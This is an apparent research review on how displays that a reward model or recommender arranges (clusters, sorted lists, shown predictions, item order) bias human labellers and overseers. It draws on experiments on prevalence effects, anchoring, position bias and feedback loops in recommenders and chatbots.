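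One user labelled 150 images in 4 minutes 41 seconds with the clusters and 13 minutes 22 seconds without them. For 300 images, the times were about 12 and 44 minutes. Mousavi and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of the two sets of labels, so the trial can't show how many misplaced images the user overlooked.

Plud also keeps some of the classifier's mistakes from being seen by people, because images that the classifier labels with high confidence go straight into its training data. Only the doubtful ones reach the clustering page. After training on about 13,000 images, the best classifier was still weak on some body parts. Only 46% of the test images it labelled as arms showed arms. Arms may be hard to recognise in these photographs, and nobody repeated the rounds with the doubtful images in random order, so we can't tell whether the clusters contributed to the errors.

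Whether a group hides or exposes an exception depends on how the exception differs from its neighbours. Plud's designers chose large batches because people can quickly spot an odd image among similar ones, such as a hand on a page of feet. But the classifier's own embedding determines the groups, so a misplaced image usually resembles its neighbours in whatever the classifier has learned to detect. The image blends in if those features also dominate what a person sees at a glance, and stands out otherwise. For example, the doubled-back forearm of a folded pose might make it stand out among poses that reach the dot.

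Labels are also less reliable when software extends them to items that nobody has looked at. In *DECODE* (2026), experts sorted some of a neural network's 16,384 internal features into five categories, and software then spread their labels to the rest. The experts' labels had F1 scores, averaged over the categories, of 0.60 to 0.65, while the spread labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The gap is probably smaller for typical features, because the test used only the ambiguous features that the system had selected for the experts to label.

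Another approach, structured labelling, lets people build their own groups and rearrange them as their idea of a category changes, which suits categories that are hard to define in advance. *Revolt* (2017) reports that in crowdsourced labelling, incomplete guidelines lead people to interpret even seemingly simple concepts differently, and that screening out poor workers doesn't solve the problem. If overseers made the groups themselves, the learner's mistakes could no longer determine which poses are grouped together, but overseers would lose much of the time that automatic grouping saves.

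### Exceptions become easier to miss as they become rarer

An overseer who checks a cluster for misplaced items is doing what psychologists call visual search. In such tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, with no other change to the task.

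Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, covering tasks from finding letters to reading medical scans. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and this shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. The true average shift may be lower, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

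As a rough illustration, suppose 20 of the 40 poses in a badly formed cluster are folded, and the overseer misses 10% of them, leaving two. Later the reward model improves, and a new cluster of 40 contains only two folded poses. If the overseer now misses 35% of them, an average of 0.7 remain. A tidier display can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making the overseer more likely to miss each one, in this case by a factor of 3.5.

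The effect is stronger in experiments where people learn after every answer whether they were right. Overseers who train a reward model usually can't get this feedback, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. The search experiments may therefore overstate how many exceptions overseers would miss.

### The order of questions and items

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that a screen's structure can affect a trained model. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets and gave the same definitions, and each tweet received three sets of labels per version. The researchers then trained a language model on each version's labels and tested it on labels from all five. They measured accuracy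 by giving equal weight to tweets with and without the label.

| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
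| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The one-screen form produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also asked people to tick whatever applied, while the other forms asked about each category separately, so the difference isn't purely due to layout. The last two rows isolate order better. Whether the category was offensive language or hate speech, people found more of it when they judged it first. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

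The models learned some of these differences. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. But models did no better on test labels from their own version of the form than on those from other versions. Overall accuracy also differed little between the best and worst forms, by about 3 percentage points for offensive language and 2 for hate speech.

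Labels can also drift during a session. Jacob Beck, who worked on the tweet experiment, found in his doctoral research that people became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more labels. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason for weaker labels in the second half of a task. But *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that quality was extremely stable across nine million labels from crowdworkers who had repeated the same tasks for weeks or months, so fatigue can't be a general rule for this kind of work. The drift might instead be a contrast effect, in which people get used to offensive language and later tweets seem milder by comparison.

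One labeller reported a similar effect in Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. The labellers rated texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, this person felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it shows how the effect might work when people judge writing, where there is no clear right answer.

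None of these order effects creates a confirmation loop by itself, because the order didn't depend on the model's estimates. The order would depend on them if software sorted items by predicted reward.

### People widen a category when it becomes rare

Sorting changes how common each kind of item is at any point in the task. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how such changes affect people's standards. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, with colours ranging from very purple to very blue. They said whether each dot was blue and never learned whether they were right. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50% for some students. For the others, it was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there.

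Students who saw a constant mix judged the same colours in the same way throughout. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Their answers changed noticeably only for colours near the middle of the range, because there was little doubt about the colours at either end.

The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. It also appeared when they asked students to judge repeated colours consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though the money made the shift somewhat smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

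Two further studies used judgments closer to the ones overseers make. Forty-eight students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and began to count milder faces as threats when threatening ones became rare. Another 84 students reviewed 240 proposals for scientific experiments. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching.

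This looks like the opposite of what happens in visual search, where people become less willing to report a rare target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to feedback. The same people judged whether dots were blue or purple, both with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, they called more of the borderline dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the earlier study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue.

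The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "not blue" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and tighten it. In a pilot version, the tightening was about twice as large as the loosening (1.2 standard deviations compared with 0.6). The order of the two conditions also mattered in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, where people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the rare category when the feedback stopped.

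The widening is less reliable in practical tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe a skin-lesion experiment, *How one block of trials influences the next*, that found only a weak widening without feedback. They also report that *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found no significant shift in novices or experts without feedback, while both groups became stricter with it. Blast cells are immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, so the correct answers don't depend on where people choose to draw a line, as they do when people judge whether a dot is blue.

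### A screen sorted by predicted reward

Suppose software shows poses one at a time, from the highest predicted reward to the lowest, and the overseer marks each as good or bad without knowing they are sorted. Contrast should then push the overseer's labels away from the reward model's predictions. Bad poses are rare near the top, so the overseer will probably widen the category "bad" and become more likely to catch a folded pose that the reward model has overrated. Near the bottom, good poses are rare, so the overseer will probably become more likely to recognise one that the reward model has underrated.

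The same effect can spoil judgments that the learner had right. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, which repeated the colour experiment successfully, reports that range-frequency theory can predict the size of the shift. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among the items they have seen. In a simple version, the judgment is the average of the two:

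$$J = \frac{R + F}{2}$$

Here $R$ is the item's position in the range and $F$ is the share of items that rank below it. If poses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, a pose with quality 60 gets a $J$ of 0.6 on a mixed screen. Suppose the software splits the poses into a top half and a bottom half, and people judge each pose only against the others in its half. The pose with quality 60 is a fifth of the way up the top half and gets 0.2. A pose with quality 40 is four-fifths of the way up the bottom half and gets 0.8, so the worse pose gets the higher score. A folded pose with quality 20, wrongly placed in the top half, ranks last there and gets 0.

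Real overseers would remember some of the other half, so the reversal would be less extreme. Surroundings should also affect comparisons less than separate ratings, because two poses shown side by side have the same surroundings. Under this formula, the better of two poses in the same set always keeps the higher score. But an overseer who compares whole groups has to decide which poses belong together, and the same experiment on colour found that surroundings affect such judgements too. People rated the similarity of items differently when 90% of the items came from one category.

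The prediction changes if overseers know how the screen is sorted. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into blast and non-blast cells. In one, 39 students worked through equal numbers of blocks with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts, so half of the cells overall were blasts. The researchers told students the share of blasts before each block. Students missed more blasts in blocks where blasts were rarer, even though they received no feedback in the main part of the experiment.

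In a second experiment, one group worked mostly on blocks with only 10% blasts and missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. When Epping and colleagues combined seven people's answers by majority vote, the miss rate rose, as the majority-vote model predicts. Knowing that blasts were rare was enough to cause these misses, without any display suggesting a wrong answer.

Levari and colleagues also warned some students that blue dots would become less common, but those students still widened their category of blue. They didn't know how rare the dots would become, whereas the students judging blood cells knew the exact share and had practised with feedback. An overseer's vague idea that the screen is sorted may therefore have little effect on their judgments, while a heading such as "95% likely to be good" could have a large one.

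### When accurate overseers miss the learner's mistakes

Overseers who know the share of bad items have a good reason to become stricter about reporting them. Signal detection theory, the framework behind most of these search studies, shows why. Suppose each pose gives the overseer a noisy impression of how bad it is. The quantity $d'$ measures how far apart the average impressions of good and bad poses lie, in standard deviations of the noise. The overseer calls a pose bad if the impression is above a cut-off. If a share $\pi$ of the poses are bad, and good poses have an average impression of 0, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

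$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With $d' = 2$ and an even mix, this overseer misses 16% of bad poses. If only 10% are bad, the best cut-off for rejecting a pose is higher, and the overseer misses 54% of the bad ones. Raising the cut-off still increases overall accuracy from 84% to 93%, because the overseer wrongly rejects very few good poses. Paying people for accuracy would encourage them to raise it.

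An overseer using the best cut-off misses more than half of the bad poses when they make up less than $1/(1+e^{d'^2/2})$ of all poses. This fraction depends heavily on how difficult the task is.

| Distance between good and bad, $d'$ | Accuracy on an even mix | Share of bad items below which most are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 1.1% |

Overseers would miss most of the learner's mistakes on a hard task even if more than a third of the items in the top group were misplaced. On an easy task, such as seeing whether a fingertip is on a dot, they would miss most mistakes only if almost no items in that group were misplaced.

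The problem can also grow as the learner improves. Better predictions leave fewer mistakes in the top group, and overseers who know this raise their cut-off again. With $d' = 2$, they catch 46% of bad poses when 10% are bad, 10% when 1% are bad, and under 1% when 0.1% are bad. When fewer than about 0.6% of poses are bad, the proportion they catch falls faster than the share of bad poses. If the learner's doubt matches the share of bad poses, this meets the condition on noticing in the confirmation trap that Biechy and colleagues describe, though the trap's other conditions would still have to hold. Real people may adjust their cut-off less than the formula recommends.

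Commercial labelling makes this more plausible, because many platforms mix in test items with known answers and tell people how they did. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept blast cells at 20% of the images that needed labels, but raised their share of the test items from 20% to 50%. People who saw the even mix missed fewer blasts, so feedback on the test items had changed their standards for the other images. The better labels also led to more reliable neural networks.

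### Which arrangements favour the learner's belief

The direction of the effect depends on how overseers use the arrangement and what they know about it. The table shows how the evidence applies to an item that the model in training has put in the wrong place.

| Arrangement | Likely effect on a misplaced item | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A group that receives one label | Keeps the group's label unless someone removes it | Follows from the design, but the miss rate is unknown |
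| A group that people search for exceptions | Harder to catch as exceptions become rarer | Strong in visual search, weaker without feedback |
| A sorted sequence, with no feedback or information about the sorting | Easier to catch | Strong for dots, faces and research proposals, weak or absent for medical images |
| A sorted sequence, with feedback or a known share of exceptions | Harder to catch | Strong for colours, shapes and medical images |
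| Two items from the same group, side by side | Little change | An inference from range-frequency theory |

On average, arrangement seems to affect labels less than suggested answers do. Question order changed the share of hate speech labels by at most about 7 percentage points, whereas GPT-4's suggestions at least doubled the share of the suggested tags that majorities of annotators chose. Labels also drifted only slightly over a labelling session.

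For the items that the learner has got wrong, though, the gap may be much smaller. Students who knew that blasts were rare missed about half of them. People whom Beck and colleagues showed wrong emissions figures missed between 18% and 69% of them, depending on the kind of error. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but knowing that exceptions are rare can evidently cause as many misses as some wrong suggestions do. A reward-sorted display with a visible score would combine the two influences, since the score both suggests an answer and indicates how rare exceptions should be. None of these experiments separates their effects by showing the same misplaced items in random order, in a sorted order that people don't know about, and in a sorted order with the scores visible.

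## Feedback loops in recommender systems and chatbots

Online recommender systems choose films, songs, news or products for each user, learn from the user's response, and use what they learn to choose the next list. They rank items by predicted appeal, and some also show users the prediction. They are the most studied case of a learner that arranges what people judge. Clicks and ratings are easy to record, which has helped researchers run experiments on users for more than twenty years.

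The loop starts when the system scores the available items and lists the highest-scoring ones first. The user looks at the first few and clicks on one or two. The system then retrains, typically treating a click as a sign of interest. If it has overrated a dull film, the film gets clicks at the top of the list that it wouldn't have got lower down, and those clicks seem to confirm the score. When a good film is underrated, few people scroll far enough to expose the mistake. This makes it hard to tell which clicks come from people's own preferences and which come from earlier recommendations, a problem that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

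Recommenders are designed to use their estimates to choose what to display, so nobody needs to test whether the estimates affect the display. The experiments on people examine how what they see affects their judgments.

### Ratings that follow a displayed prediction

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested this link on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users re-rated films while the site showed some of them a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating, while those who saw a false one tended to move towards it. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a false prediction could turn a positive rating into a negative one, or the reverse. Predictions also influenced ratings of films that users hadn't rated before. The researchers concluded that more accurate later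 ratings would take longer than expected to correct a recommender's errors. But users noticed when predictions were poor and became less satisfied with the system.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, measured how strongly a predicted rating pulls people's own ratings toward it. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5. The second experiment used a real recommender, trained on ratings from people who had seen no predictions, and moved its prediction for a television show up or down by 1.5 points. The third did the same with jokes, using shifts of several sizes. In the table, the pull is the difference between the average ratings in the high and low conditions, divided by the 3-point difference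 between the predictions.

| What people rated | Difference in ratings | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, prediction shown after viewing | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, prediction from a system "in its early stages" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various television shows, real recommender | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real recommender | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Whether people saw the prediction before or after watching made no reliable difference, so the number probably affected how they chose a rating more than how much they enjoyed the show. The description of the system did seem to matter. When the researchers called the system an early version and its prediction tentative, the prediction's effect on ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the later journal article on this research, also concludes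 that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. An overseer who knows that a reward model is still in training may therefore discount its scores.

The mathematical models left open whether the pull of a displayed score fades as the score gets closer to the truth, and the joke experiment helps to answer this. Ratings moved by an average of about 0.35 points for each point the researchers had shifted the prediction, whether the shift was small or large. This matches the averaging model, in which a proportional pull only delays the correction of an early error. The pull is about as strong as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. But some people followed the predictions closely and others not at all, with correlations between the shift and a person's ratings ranging from −0.27 to 0.87.

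A proportional pull also makes the system look more accurate than it is. If a prediction is one point too high and the user's rating moves 0.35 points towards it, the measured error is 0.65 points. A company that compared displayed predictions with later ratings would underestimate every error by about a third.

None of these experiments retrained the recommender on the altered ratings. They also measured tastes, which have no correct answer, so we can't learn from them whether people would follow a prediction that is plainly wrong.

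### Clicks that follow position

Most recommenders and search engines show no score, but an item's place in the list still suggests how good it is. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. Some students saw Google's results in their normal order, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None suspected any manipulation. Separate judges ranked the short descriptions of the results by how promising they looked. For the normal search pages in the main study, the judges saw these descriptions in random order, which is a neutral display in the sense used here.

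Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often. Across the normal and swapped pages combined, when the judges considered the first result better, students clicked on it alone 34 times and on the second alone twice. When the judges considered the second result better, students still clicked on the first alone 15 times and on the second alone 9 times.

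A learner that treated each of these 24 clicks as a vote would rank the worse result higher, because only 38% of the clicks went to the better one. The figures come from only 11 students, so the true share could be above one half. But the example shows how the order of results can have the same effect as a wrong suggestion, even when that order contains no explicit judgment.

Reversing the whole page created a much larger ranking error. The average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had followed quality alone on a page of ten results, it would have moved to about 8.3, so the actual shift was about a quarter as large. They did look at more results and click less often overall, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong with the list.

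A learner can still get the right ranking from clicks if it takes the order of the results into account. Joachims and colleagues tried counting a click only as a preference for the clicked result over those the user had skipped above it. On the reversed pages, 83% of these preferences matched the judges', about the same as on normal pages and nearly as high as the judges' agreement with one another. The rule works because a user who skips the top result is choosing against the system's ranking. A click on the first result produces no preference, so the learner would ignore the 15 misleading clicks and learn a correct preference from the 9 clicks on the better result.

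Another rule took a click to mean that the user preferred that result to the one directly below it. On normal pages, these preferences matched the judges' 76% of the time, but a user who always clicked the first result would score 62%, because the rule mostly produces preferences that agree with the existing order. A learner trained on such preferences would seem to learn from people while mainly repeating its own ranking.

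### Planted errors in songs and comments

To find out whether an early error lasts, researchers have to introduce one and track what happens. In a related experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could download songs they didn't know, either with or without information about earlier visitors' choices. The more this information influenced people, the bigger the hits were and the harder they were to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly.

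In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts used a similar market with 12,207 participants. They let a popularity ranking develop and then inverted it in some copies of the market, so that the least downloaded song appeared most popular. People in another copy still saw the true ranking. New downloads updated the false counts, which gave people a chance to correct the error.

This experiment comes close to the paired test for lock-in, because the songs were the same and only the displayed popularity differed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking as a whole didn't hold. People also downloaded fewer songs in the inverted markets.

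*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, offers an explanation for such recoveries. Even if many people choose whatever is popular, a substantial minority may choose what is best. Their choices make the better option a little more popular, which gives people who choose later a reason to pick it too.

Whether this works depends on what the display shows. In an invented example, 80% of people copy others, and the other 20% judge for themselves and choose the better of two songs 70% of the time. The better song starts with only 10% of the downloads. If each copier follows a randomly chosen person from the previous round, the better song's share rises to 22%, then 32%, and reaches half by the fifth round. If copiers all choose whichever song is in first place, its share rises to 14% and stays there. Copying is equally common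 in both cases, but copiers learn of small gains only in the first. A display that shows how much support each option has may therefore be safer than one that shows only the winner.

A field experiment in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) introduced a much smaller error on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. About 6,000 comments, chosen at random, each received one false vote. About two-thirds of these votes were positive. The other comments served as controls.

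A false positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the effect persisted over the five months and raised final scores by 25%. The average score on the site was 1.9, so the increase was about half a point, but comments with a false positive vote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

False downvotes had no lasting effect on average, according to Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias. They made some readers more likely to vote a comment down but made even more readers vote it up, apparently because those readers thought the score was unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor and his colleagues also found little sign that the false votes had attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

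Planted errors of the same size therefore lasted when they were positive and disappeared when they were negative. If overseers behaved like these readers, they would be more likely to raise the rating of behaviour that the learner had underrated than to lower the rating of behaviour that it had overrated, such as the folded poses. But the asymmetry may reflect the friendliness of a discussion site, where readers may want to defend a stranger from an undeserved negative vote, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot arm.

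Votes on such a site also add up. A comment's score can stay too high because readers have moved on to newer discussions, without anyone rereading the comment and agreeing with it. This is closer to the case of items that nobody judges again than to a loop in which a high score keeps attracting new support.

Aral points out that deleting a fake review doesn't remove its influence on the genuine reviews that followed. Reward learning would have the same problem. Replacing a misleading display with a neutral one would improve new judgments, but the reward model would still train on the old ones unless developers removed them or gave them less weight.

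In both experiments, people saw false information about other people's choices rather than a model's mistaken estimate, and no model was retrained on the results. The first difference could matter because a crowd's choices reveal something about quality that a single learner's estimate may not. *Leading the Herd Astray* also can't show how people would respond if they knew that an algorithm had produced the ranking. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) reports that people still follow the crowd when they interact with bots. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces, people learned a bias from a network's answers but not from other people's, so we can't assume that a learner's display would have a weaker effect than a popularity count.

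### What simulations assume and what they find

Simulations can run the whole loop many times, but they have to assume how people behave. Chaney and colleagues assume that tastes never change. Each simulated user has a fixed value for every item and can see most of it in advance. The system ranks the items, and the user picks the one with the highest product of its apparent value and a factor for its position:

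$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \left( n_i^{-0.8} \times P_i \right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the item's position in the list and $P_i$ is the part of its value that the user can see. The factor is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth. For the user to choose it over the first item, the second item must look 1.7 times as valuable, and the tenth 6.3 times. Chaney and colleagues chose this formula to match the observed effect of position on clicks and report that their findings also held for other formulas.

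One study simulated communities of 100 users with six kinds of recommender, including one that ranked items at random and one that knew everyone's true preferences. The recommender trained only once in some runs and retrained at every step on all the choices so far in others. Users' behaviour became more alike, and repeated retraining made the effect stronger. Users gained nothing from this convergence, and those whose behaviour converged most tended to benefit least from the recommendations. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for running such simulations, describes the study's main result as more similarity than users would show if everyone received recommendations matching their real preferences.

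The simulation assumes that position influences each choice, so it isn't new evidence of that influence. The stronger effect of repeated retraining is a finding, because nothing in the formula requires it. This is useful for the question of arrangement because retraining amplified the effect even though the users' tastes were fixed and their only distortion was a preference for items near the top. However, each user could choose an item only once, so they had no chance to reconsider a bad choice. Greater similarity between users also isn't the same as a particular error surviving.

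Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from the opposite assumption, that recommendations change people's tastes. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the user clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. In their simulation, a click raises $\mu$ by a small amount $\delta$ and a refusal lowers it by the same amount, so the average change each time the item appears is

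$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mu] = \delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}} - 1\right)$$

If $\delta$ is positive, this has the same sign as $\mu$, so mild interest tends to grow and mild dislike to deepen. With $\delta = 0.01$, a user who starts with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time. After the item has appeared about 280 times, interest has typically risen to 3 and the click rate to 95%.

Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Interest moves to one extreme and never returns if each change is limited in size and, far enough from the middle, the average change is outwards by at least some fixed amount. They call this strong degeneracy. A weaker kind requires only that interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point, even if it comes back. This condition is so mild that it can hold even for users whose interest tends to return to the middle, because an endless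 series of random steps will sometimes produce a very long run in one direction.

Strong degeneracy depends on the assumption that clicking makes people more interested. If people instead tire of what they click on, $\delta$ is negative and their interest drifts back towards zero. The simulation drew $\delta$ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so it was negative for about half the items. The paper says that interest in every item becomes extreme, but under its own rule this happens only for items with a positive $\delta$.

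Users' interests narrowed faster when the recommender was more accurate. Over 5,000 steps, a system with exact information about users' current interests drove those interests to extremes fastest, followed by two systems that had to learn them from clicks, and then by random recommendations. This differs from lock-in because a system can estimate users' interests correctly at every moment and still change them through its recommendations.

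Jiang and colleagues show that the number of items matters too. With a fixed collection, the system must keep showing at least one item forever, and interest in that item may become extreme. If new items arrive fast enough, the system can limit how often it shows each one. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends the theory to users whose interests also shift at random, and notes that researchers still lack a full account of when such loops arise.

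### Evidence from real platforms

The evidence from real platforms is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite one analysis of MovieLens that found the range of recommendations and viewing narrowed over time, and one of Facebook that found people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* lists randomised trials and observational studies that found recommenders reinforced people's views, and others that found no such effect. It adds that systematic reviews haven't settled the question.

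Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations, for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted suggestions. Even heavily slanted suggestions had little effect on people's policy views. But the experiments were short, and they tested opinions that people may have held for years.

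In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts in the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is closer to a test of arrangement than most work on recommenders, although moving a post down a long feed often means that nobody sees it.

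*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a third experiment, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it didn't move back. The researchers attribute this to users continuing to follow accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. What people are shown can therefore keep influencing them after the display changes, if their responses to it have changed what they will see later.

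All three experiments measured how recommendations affected people, but not what a recommender then learned from those people, which is the second half of the loop. Political attitudes are also a poor match for judgments about whether an answer is correct or a robot has completed its task.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

A chatbot influences people differently from a recommender system because it writes the content itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what the users write. Its formal model, in which people count recycled evidence as new, predicts that the group will settle on a false belief once mutual trust passes a threshold. The paper also tests the idea with simulated people and with records of real conversations.

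In the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a controversial question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people then updated their views, trusting the authority as much as the researchers had told them to. On all four questions, opinions became less varied and gathered near one end of the scale.

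Much of this agreement follows from the design, because the researchers told the agents to consult a single source that the agents considered an expert, and no new evidence came in from outside. The move to an extreme is more surprising, because an authority that averaged opinions would have drawn everyone towards the middle. Recycled confidence might explain it, but the language model's own leanings could also have pushed the group in one direction. The researchers acknowledge that future simulations should add new evidence, since a belief is locked in only if people keep it when the evidence is against it.

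For real conversations, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree with similar concepts on the same branch, and measured diversity with the formula

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen mentions, $u$ and $v$. $D$ is 1 if every pair is unrelated, because the smallest shared branch is then the whole tree, and 0 if all mentions are of the same concept.

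The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, their diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity bent downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers argue that most other causes change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version played a part. The results for one switch varied with the measure used. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six estimates pointed to a fall in diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

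The bends could have other explanations. A new version may be better at a few popular tasks, so people may start using it more for those. This would reduce diversity when the version is released, without any belief passing from users to the model and back. People may also have divided their work differently between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, though the researchers doubt that this explains the gap for moral and political concepts. They say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe the results as early evidence.

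The measure is also very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, suppose one concept makes up 1% of all mentions and everything else is unrelated. Two random mentions will both be of that concept only once in 10,000 pairs, but this lowers $D$ from 1 to about 0.67. A small group of people sending similar requests could therefore look like a broad loss of diversity. The researchers reduced this risk by removing nearly 98,000 conversations whose openings matched many others, and by checking their results with different measures.

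Even a confirmed loss of diversity wouldn't show that users had adopted a chatbot's errors. People can write about fewer subjects while becoming better informed about them. The analysis also doesn't trace any belief from users' messages into a new version's training, which it would need to do to show that chatbots and users influence each other in a loop.

### How closely overseers resemble these users

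Recommenders and reward learning share a basic cycle, but a click is a weaker judgment than a comparison. A person searching the web clicks on a result after reading only a short description of the page. In the search experiment, preferences drawn from clicks matched judges' opinions of the descriptions 83% of the time, but their opinions of the full pages only 78%. An overseer who compares two clips watches both before answering, so a clip's position should affect the answer less than a search result's position affects clicks.

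That protection is weaker when overseers choose what to inspect. An overseer using CLRVis, for example, may open only a few of the dots before circling a group. In this respect the task is more like browsing a list of results than judging a pair, so the evidence on position is more relevant. Designers of such a map could apply the lesson from Joachims and colleagues by recording which dots the overseer opened and giving less weight to comparisons that include unopened states.

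Recommender users can also change their minds about what they like, and there may be no fact about which preference was right. In a task like the robot arm, the goal stays the same whatever the overseer has seen. Judging essays or chatbot answers is somewhere in between, because people may still be working out their standards as they label. To call a lasting change an error, an experimenter would need something separate to compare it with, such as the judgments of similar people who had never seen what the learner displayed.

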